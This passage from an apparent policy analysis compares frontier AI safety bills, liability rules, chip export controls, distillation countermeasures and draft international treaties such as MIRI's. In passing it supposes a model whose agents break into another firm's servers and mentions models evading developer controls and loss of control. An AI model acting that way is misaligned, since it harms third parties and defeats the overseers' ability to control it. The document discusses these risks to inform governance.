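The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would close the gap in the EU's law. The regulator could also make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties and that the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

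FRONTIER mainly makes developers more visible. In the July version, anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, explains that a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also had to publish a framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register. Companies that train efficiently could avoid all these requirements, since compute thresholds quickly become outdated.

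None of the three proposals can pass soon. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, is still a draft. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce all three in the next Congress.

### Whether federal law should override state law

The main dispute in earlier bills was federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Trump said in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill limited the override to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover, according to the Office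 of Rep. Trahan. In September, Senate negotiators were still offering a trade, in a draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

For now, the argument for leaving state laws alone is stronger than companies' complaint about inconsistent rules, because every binding US law on frontier safety is a state law. A weak federal law that overrode the states could leave an unwilling developer with fewer duties than it has today. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The companies' complaint is fair, but the inconsistency is a minor nuisance. From January, a developer that discovers an incident will have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California, and it can meet both deadlines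 by keeping to the shorter one.

### One unwilling developer under each regime

Suppose a Californian company has $1 billion in annual revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. On 1 January 2027 it starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, its first above 10^26. The run finishes on 1 March, and the company begins using the model internally. On 15 March the model's agents break into another firm's servers, without hurting anyone, and the company notices the same day. It plans to release the model on 1 May and will tell officials only what the law requires. For comparison, assume Congress has passed each federal bill by 1 January.

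| Regime | What the company has to report | Who can stop the model | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework at the start; break-in by 30 March, if it counts; risk report on 1 May | Nobody | – |
| New York | Much the same, but break-in by 18 March | Nobody | – |
| EU, if it plans to sell there | Notice by 15 January; serious incidents without undue delay | European Commission | No fixed deadline |
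| China, if it plans to sell there | Security assessment and filing before release | Cyberspace Administration | Before release |
| Current US practice | Nothing by federal law | Commerce Department, through export controls | Days, once officials know |
| SAFE AI Act | Little until July 2028, then tests before internal use | Commerce Secretary | Almost at once in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Application for approval | Commerce Department | Before release, once licensing begins |
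| FRONTIER Act | Transparency and incident reports | Commerce Department | Once officials judge it dangerous |

The state laws would give officials some information about this company but would not delay the model. Officials might not learn about its internal use before the release. If the company sends California its first summary three months after it starts using the model, the summary will arrive on 1 June, a month after the release.

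The MONITOR Act would stop the release but perhaps not the internal use, since its licence is for releasing a model. An unwilling developer could keep the model private and use it to work on the next one. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then this model would have been on sale for 14 months. Even if every company waited 90 days, the longest wait Amodei recommends, before using a new model to build the next, six generations could be built in those 18 months.

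The emergency power would fill part of the gap, but officials can use it only if they know about the danger. In this example, they are most likely to find out before May from the firm whose servers the agents entered. Congress could help by making the rules on incident reporting and evaluator access take effect within weeks and leaving the detailed standards until later.

### Disclosure, licensing or liability

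These laws combine three methods. Disclosure makes a developer reveal what it is doing, licensing makes it get permission first, and liability makes it pay for the harm it causes. Zuckerberg thinks liability and competition for customers are already enough.

One advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict which tests matter, because a company that expects to pay for damage will look for the cheapest precautions itself. Liability also applies to models below any compute threshold. Meta's settlement of about $18 billion over its platforms' effects on children was roughly 9% of a year's revenue, far more than the maximum penalty it could face for a single violation of any state AI law.

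Liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent harm that is too large for them to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is at most $100 million. If victims could prove who was responsible only half the time, this would fall to $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removes the risk would save society $1 billion in expected damage, but it would cost the developer more than it saves in expected payments. If the potential damage were only $1 billion, the developer could pay in full and its incentives would be about right.

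Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring insurance, as the United States has done for nuclear power stations since 1957, which would give insurers a reason to inspect developers. Courts could also award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed. The SAFE AI Act would move in this direction by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer would then have to pay damages after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if nothing worse had happened.

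Europe's version is less useful here because only individuals can claim, not companies like Hugging Face. The new EU directive lets people claim for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

Amodei considers liability necessary but not sufficient, and would keep it alongside compulsory audits. Given the numbers above, he is right about the largest risks. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a court may not be able to compensate for a loss of control over AI.

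Disclosure alone is also not enough to restrain a developer that does not mind a bad reputation. Of the three methods, only licensing can stop such a developer beforehand, but it depends on tests that can miss dangerous abilities, and it gives officials a lot of power. A government that distrusts its own testers could require disclosure from everyone and block a model only when there is evidence of danger, with a quick appeal to a court. FRONTIER is closest to this design, though it would be stronger with the SAFE AI Act's liability and tests before internal use.

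### Regulatory capture and small firms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

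Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The main problem is the word "imminent", because officials can rarely show before a release that a disaster is about to happen. Anthropic's concern about unlimited discretion is reasonable, given that it received the June letter, but a right to a hearing would protect it from arbitrary decisions without such a high legal threshold. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after safety advocates complained, the company said it would revise the draft.

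Secrecy can also favour large companies. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the testing framework. A large company that has read the rules can design a model to pass, while a smaller one that hasn't must guess what they require.

Compliance costs threaten small firms less than critics suggest, provided the thresholds stay high. Suppose a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $5 million a year. That would take a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year, but such a firm can't afford a 10^26 run, which costs about $56 million in chip time alone. A developer just above FRONTIER's threshold of $1 billion over three years would lose about 1.5%. The Office of Rep. Obernolte similarly argues that basing coverage on research spending spares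 smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". Delay could hurt small firms more than fees, because a two-month wait for a licence that would only inconvenience Google could put a company with six months of cash left out of business.

### Developers based abroad

Lawmakers can extend a law to foreign developers much more easily than they can enforce it against them. RAISE applies to any model developed, deployed or operated in New York. The July version of FRONTIER covers any company in "interstate or foreign commerce", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The EU's duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there. China's measures let the Cyberspace Administration have foreign services blocked if they break the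 rules.

To enforce a legal duty on a developer, a government in practice needs leverage, such as customers, assets or staff in its territory that the developer could lose. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models from elsewhere, and the order did not slow its research in China.

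A developer can also stay out of a market by choice. Meta kept some of its Llama models from European users because of uncertainty about EU rules. Withholding a model protects Europeans from some harms, but not from a catastrophe that starts in another country. Closing a market therefore works best on a company that needs customers there. A state-funded laboratory may not need them, although it may still need foreign chips.

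## Withholding chips, cloud computing and model access

A laboratory in Beijing can ignore a US safety law, but it may still depend on companies that have to obey the US government. The government can slow the laboratory down by barring those companies from selling it chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing or access to stronger models. Suppliers can also refuse on their own. A refusal delays the project but doesn't make its staff more careful, so its value depends on how others use the extra time.

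### Why a few firms can refuse to supply

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon and combines the processors with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. For the finest layers, it uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs roughly $200 million or more and contains mirrors from Germany and a light source developed in San Diego. A country that wants its own supply of advanced chips has to replace several companies like these, each with decades of experience.

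The United States has authority over much of this chain because nearly every advanced chip depends on American software, tools or parts. Its foreign direct product rule requires a US licence for certain goods made abroad with US technology. The United States can therefore stop a factory in Taiwan from supplying a customer in China.

| Input | Who could refuse | How soon it matters | What the buyer can do instead |
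|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and a few others | Years | Use older machines or develop its own |
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC | Months, since the buyer keeps the chips it has | Smuggle, rent or buy domestic chips |
| Rented computing | Cloud providers and data centre owners | Days | Rent elsewhere or through a front company |
| Access to stronger models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Days | Use false accounts or another company's model |

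### Export licences

In October 2022, the United States restricted China's AI industry as a whole for the first time, stopping Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips there. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes the controls as a landmark in relations between the two countries. Nvidia soon designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell in China.

CSIS's later history, *Where the Chips Fall*, finds two mistakes in the first rule. Officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too much on limiting the speed of connections between chips, because manufacturers could understate that speed or make it adjustable after the sale.

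The controls on chipmaking tools also had gaps. They were supposed to hold Chinese factories at about the 14-nanometre generation, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC made it on older lithography machines by exposing some layers several times. This method is slow and wastes more chips, which is one reason Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* covers a later attempt to close the gaps. Officials added 140 names to the Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and rewarded countries such as Japan and the Netherlands for adopting similar controls.

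The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened export rules for AI chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review of licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but the newer Blackwell generation remains off limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales help China develop better frontier models. A Chinese developer can match a cluster of Blackwell B200s by buying about 2.5 times as many H200s and paying for the extra power.

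### The November rule on rented chips

For years, Chinese companies could often legally rent access to chips they could not buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, decided that providing cloud computing was not an export.

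A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap by regulating the chips in the data centre. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

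That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers scores about 15,800. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than five years for a training run of 10^26 operations but less than three weeks for one of 10^24. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough chips for a frontier run but still allows smaller projects.

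Data centres that share resources over a network count as one site. Unconnected data centres apparently count separately, so a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several providers. These separate clusters would be awkward for one large training run but adequate for experiments or generating training data.

Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with US headquarters. These licences matter because the main rule depends on what the exporter knows, and companies that rent chips through intermediaries can hide who the real user is. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule's full effect will not be visible until then.

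Chips inside the United States remain a gap because installing them there requires no export. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill, would give BIS clearer authority over remote use. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS supports the idea but considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

### Checking a chip's location electronically

Licences are less useful if a buyer can ship the chips on to somebody else. One remedy is to have each chip reply to a signal from a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sends its signal has come from at most 500 km away (200 × 5 ÷ 2). If the server is in Singapore, that reply shows the chip is not in China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the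 chip is far away, since network congestion can also delay replies from nearby chips.

The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, or another computer could answer for it. A valid reply shows where the chip is but not who is using it, so Moonshot could use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without affecting the result. Location checks therefore complement a rule on renting but cannot replace it. By late 2025 Nvidia had built location software that its customers could choose to install, which suggests the basic method is practical.

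Engineers have proposed stronger features, such as chips that stop working unless the manufacturer renews a digital licence, or that cannot connect to more than a set number of other chips. These could slow a project even after it had obtained the hardware. But they require much more trust than location checks, because a foreign buyer would have to believe that the United States would never switch off, say, a hospital's computers in a trade dispute. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips should have no "kill switches".

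### The three chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is close to putting several of these controls into law. The House released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and a vote could follow within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill contains versions of three proposals. It is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

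| Proposal | What it would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH | Ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months; give Congress power over advanced chip exports | Leaves older chips such as the H200 to case-by-case decisions |
| Chip Security | Require companies to track exported chips | Slow deadlines; leaves the method largely to officials |
| MATCH | Press allies to stop selling China more types of chipmaking equipment | Softer than the original; depends partly on allies |

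Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told reporters that the softened MATCH Act would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies may currently export to China. He also said the legislation would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. The November rule already requires one, but a future administration could withdraw a rule more easily than it could ignore a statute.

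The Chip Security Act may work too slowly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Officials may choose location checks or only "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that the owner of a site could move smuggled chips before an inspection it expected. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection doesn't depend on any. Nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem by arriving at short notice. The year's delay also matters because, if chip sales keep doubling every nine months, the computing power sold in that year will be about two and a half times what was sold in the year before.

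### Refusing customers and preventing distillation

Even without a government order, a cloud provider could refuse to rent a large cluster to any developer that lacks a safety framework or an outside auditor. This would also affect careless domestic developers, which export controls don't cover. Providers would have to decide separately, because a joint boycott could breach antitrust law. A developer refused by one provider could therefore go to a competitor. Refusals would have little effect on developers such as xAI that have their own data centres.

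Model developers can also try to stop rivals from distilling their models. Distillation takes thousands or millions of questions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many could have looked like busy customers' accounts.

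To limit distillation, developers can check customers' identities, search for many accounts asking coordinated questions, and hide a model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. Stricter checks inconvenience honest customers, and they protect little if a rival's model is nearly as good. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it. Limits on distillation therefore work best when every leading developer has them, and they don't protect open-weight models.

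### The effect on Chinese developers so far

The controls looked like a failure in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading US systems despite the company's limited computing resources (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that American policy was at a crossroads.

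White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of evading US restrictions. He said it had used Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, in Thailand and had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan's *White House* (2026) notes that Huang disagreed. Fable had been public for only about five weeks when K3 came out, and was suspended for part of that time. Distilling it could therefore have helped only with the last stages of training. If Kratsios was right about the chips, K3 is evidence of weak enforcement more than of Chinese independence from US technology.

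By late November the outlook for Chinese developers had worsened. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed insiders, reported that Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai had missed a November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because US companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could delay the model into 2027.

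A simple calculation shows that Moonshot's forecast is plausible. If each year its computing power normally doubles and its algorithms become six times as efficient, its effective computing power grows 12-fold a year, or about 3.5-fold between releases six months apart. The table shows how long the same advance would take with less hardware.

| Moonshot's hardware | Time to the next comparable advance |
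|---|---|
| Doubles each year, as before | 6 months |
| Stays at its present level | 8 months |
| Falls by half, then stays level | 13 months |
| Falls by three-quarters, then stays level | 18 months |

Losing half its computing would therefore cause roughly the delay that Moonshot expects. Most of that loss happens once, though. If its hardware then stayed level, later advances would take about eight months each. The calculation probably understates the restrictions' effect, because the company needs chips to discover more efficient algorithms and to serve customers. But Moonshot's forecast assumes that it loses all overseas computing, while the rule lets it keep renting below the threshold.

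Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so this estimate is also a fair guide to the lag of the best open-weight models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months, which is well within Epoch's range. But nine months now covers more progress than it did in 2023, because AI capabilities are advancing faster.

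Chinese chips are also filling some of the gap. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' questions is easier to move to new hardware than training a frontier model, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. But every Nvidia chip that DeepSeek no longer needs for serving users can be used for training.

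### What the controls caused

The November rule can't have caused Z.ai to miss a November release, because it took effect more than halfway through the month. Better protection against distillation probably contributed, as insiders said. The model's size may also have contributed. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released instead, and large training runs are often late even without foreign restrictions.

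Some of China's chip shortage was the Chinese government's choice rather than the result of US denial. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed, and the H200s stored in Hong Kong were waiting for Chinese approval, not US approval.

China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the 2022 controls. It created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The 2022 controls probably sped up this effort by guaranteeing customers for Huawei, but nobody can say by how much. They also limited how many chips Huawei could make for those customers, which is why the Horinger data centre has only about 7% of the computing capacity of its largest US counterpart.

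The clearest sign that the November rule itself is having an effect is in the rental market. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching US customers to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A 7% fall over a few weeks could have other causes, but together with the search for new customers it suggests that some Chinese companies have already lost access.

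### The case against withholding

Huang called US export controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given local companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. He would prefer Chinese developers to build on American technology.

His point about dependence is serious, because the United States can only withhold chips that Chinese developers need. If it refuses them now, it may have less influence in a later crisis. But limited access to manufacturing equipment and memory constrains Huawei's output, so selling more Nvidia chips to China would mostly add to the country's computing power rather than displace Huawei's chips. His argument is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking machines, because China is further behind in making the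 machines. To preserve its influence, a government could restrict the machines tightly and sell a limited number of older chips, though those chips would help Chinese developers in the meantime.

Suppliers also lose money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the US government restricted its H20 chip. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips that China doesn't buy. Toolmakers may find it harder to replace the lost sales, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore have more reason than the US government to resist the MATCH Act.

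Restrictions can also damage the trust governments need to agree on safety. China condemned the three proposals in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Yu reported that the accusations against Moonshot were putting cooperation on AI at risk.

Amodei thinks export controls and talks can support each other. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that denying authoritarian states chips and chipmaking machines would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to develop AI more carefully. His September plan also includes trying to reach agreements with those states. Unless US developers had a lead, they could hardly slow down for a year without China overtaking them. A Chinese government that expected to fall behind might also be more interested in a deal.

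This argument works only if the leading developers use the buffer to slow down. If they race ahead, the controls only give China another reason to distrust them. The United States must also be willing to relax the controls in return for a good agreement, which is harder once Congress has written them into law. The 18-month limit on the Blackwell ban helps because it gives both governments a date to negotiate around.

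The controls also restrict developers by nationality, which is the wrong target if the aim is to stop unsafe practices. Z.ai received a slightly better safety grade than xAI from the Future of Life Institute in July, yet xAI can buy as many Blackwell chips as it can afford. Officials use nationality partly because it is easier to establish than carefulness, and partly because they worry about China's military as well as accidents. They could still make some licences depend on conduct. For example, BIS could let a foreign developer rent more than 750 H100s if it accepted embedded evaluators and protected its model weights. A careful company would then get more computing power than a careless one from the same country, provided its own government let the evaluators in.

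## Making and checking agreements between states

Domestic laws cannot stop a foreign project, and export controls only delay it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

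Governments, like developers, fall behind if they slow down alone. Congress could bind all American companies, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds that one country could hardly check compliance by itself, because the supply chain for AI chips spans so many countries.

An agreement between states has to set a limit, give each party a way to check the others, and name a body that runs the checks and revises the limit. It also needs terms for states that stay out, because one of them could otherwise build what the members have given up.

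### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

A paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes a full draft treaty of 15 articles. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people go on using existing AI. MIRI is best known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

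The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto (Article III). A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, organise inspections and keep the rules up to date. In an emergency its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Articles IV and V contain the main limits.

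| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 operations | No restriction |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing; only listed techniques allowed |
| Training above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of existing models above 10^23 | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility, within 120 days |

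The 10^24 limit was meant to be cautious. It is a third of the compute DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and at that rate the safety margin had disappeared by August 2026. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, it disappeared in about seven months. Negotiators adopting the draft now would need a lower limit to get the same protection.

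The limit on clusters is meant to make the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Working at half their maximum speed, they would need a week for a run of 10^22 operations and two years for one of 10^24. Fifty such clusters working together could finish the larger run in about two weeks. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if fast connections link them, and it bans research into training across scattered sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, but the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

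### Research bans and non-members

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it here because they think a limit on compute alone would have to keep falling as algorithms improved, until inspectors had to monitor home computers.

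The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case. A ban on machine learning papers would raise the same question for many more people, so a US government that signed the treaty might be unable to enforce this article at home.

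Non-members would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines from members unless the Coalition Technical Body made an exception (Article VI), though they could still rent monitored chips inside member states. Most countries would have a strong reason to join, because if the United States, its allies and China were all members, no non-member could make advanced chips for years. China would object to Taiwan signing as a state, so the draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

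A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would presumably refuse. In that case, the draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

### Where the draft is weakest

The inspection clause in the MIRI draft does not fit the rest of the design. If a member suspects a secret data centre, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host has to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. The MIRI draft does let both powers run their own intelligence-based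 checks, but these do not get inspectors into a site. Adopting the chemical weapons rule would fix most of this problem.

A deeper problem is that the draft rests on an assumption that is no longer safe. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. But in November 2026 METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If existing models can do the research, a treaty also has to control what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues concede would take much more invasive monitoring.

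They also concede that the treaty would end the US lead in AI and impose heavy costs on industry, that it could expose secrets to rivals, and that the political will for it does not exist. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify these drawbacks. A government that put the chance at 0.1% would probably not sign.

### Agreements that allow more development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, which would let development continue unless a model failed an audit. Above a compute threshold, government AI safety institutes would test each model during training, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the project. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian AI. The institutes would set the threshold. In the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, thresholds range from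 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

This would be much easier to sign than MIRI's draft, but it relies on each institute being willing to stop its own country's developers. The deepest tests need security clearance, so a Chinese institute would mostly test Chinese models and an American institute American ones, and each would know that ordering a pause helped the other country. The tests are also immature. The UK's institute has said that they cannot yet certify a system as safe, so even an honest institute could pass a dangerous model. Foreign observers at the tests would help with the conflict of interest but would not make the tests more reliable.

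*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes four institutions that governments could build one after another. Each country would first require risk assessments, and eventually official approval, for frontier training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then certify these national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with a certified system could import advanced chips. The fourth institution would be a joint project run by the United States, its allies and private companies.

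At every stage, the reward for joining is access to chips. This would be a strong incentive for a country such as Brazil, which has no other source, but a weaker one for China, which makes some of its own chips and is trying to make more. China might also see the Secure Chips Agreement as today's export controls in the form of a treaty.

Belfield assumes that frontier models will keep needing more compute, and thought the largest training run could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. Belfield says the scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train across scattered sites. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 operations is a reason for caution about the assumption.

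The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the plan's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions and leaves a decade to solve alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

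Society would still change greatly during this slowdown, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, reject the plan because they do not believe superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, but even a moderate chance of disaster would be reason enough to wait. The plan's length is a more serious difficulty, because the deal would have to survive at least two US presidential elections and possibly a change of leader in China.

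### Drawing outside projects in

A government could also offer a rival project a share in its own project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites from 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and contract the work to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

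The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% between them, and other countries and investors the rest. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies and individuals would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement is the more important safeguard, because the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes alone if companies bought all of the 23% on offer. It would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes.

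Other founders could also use kill switches in the project's data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted weights. These arrangements are meant to stop the United States from taking over the finished system. A country outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade with members.

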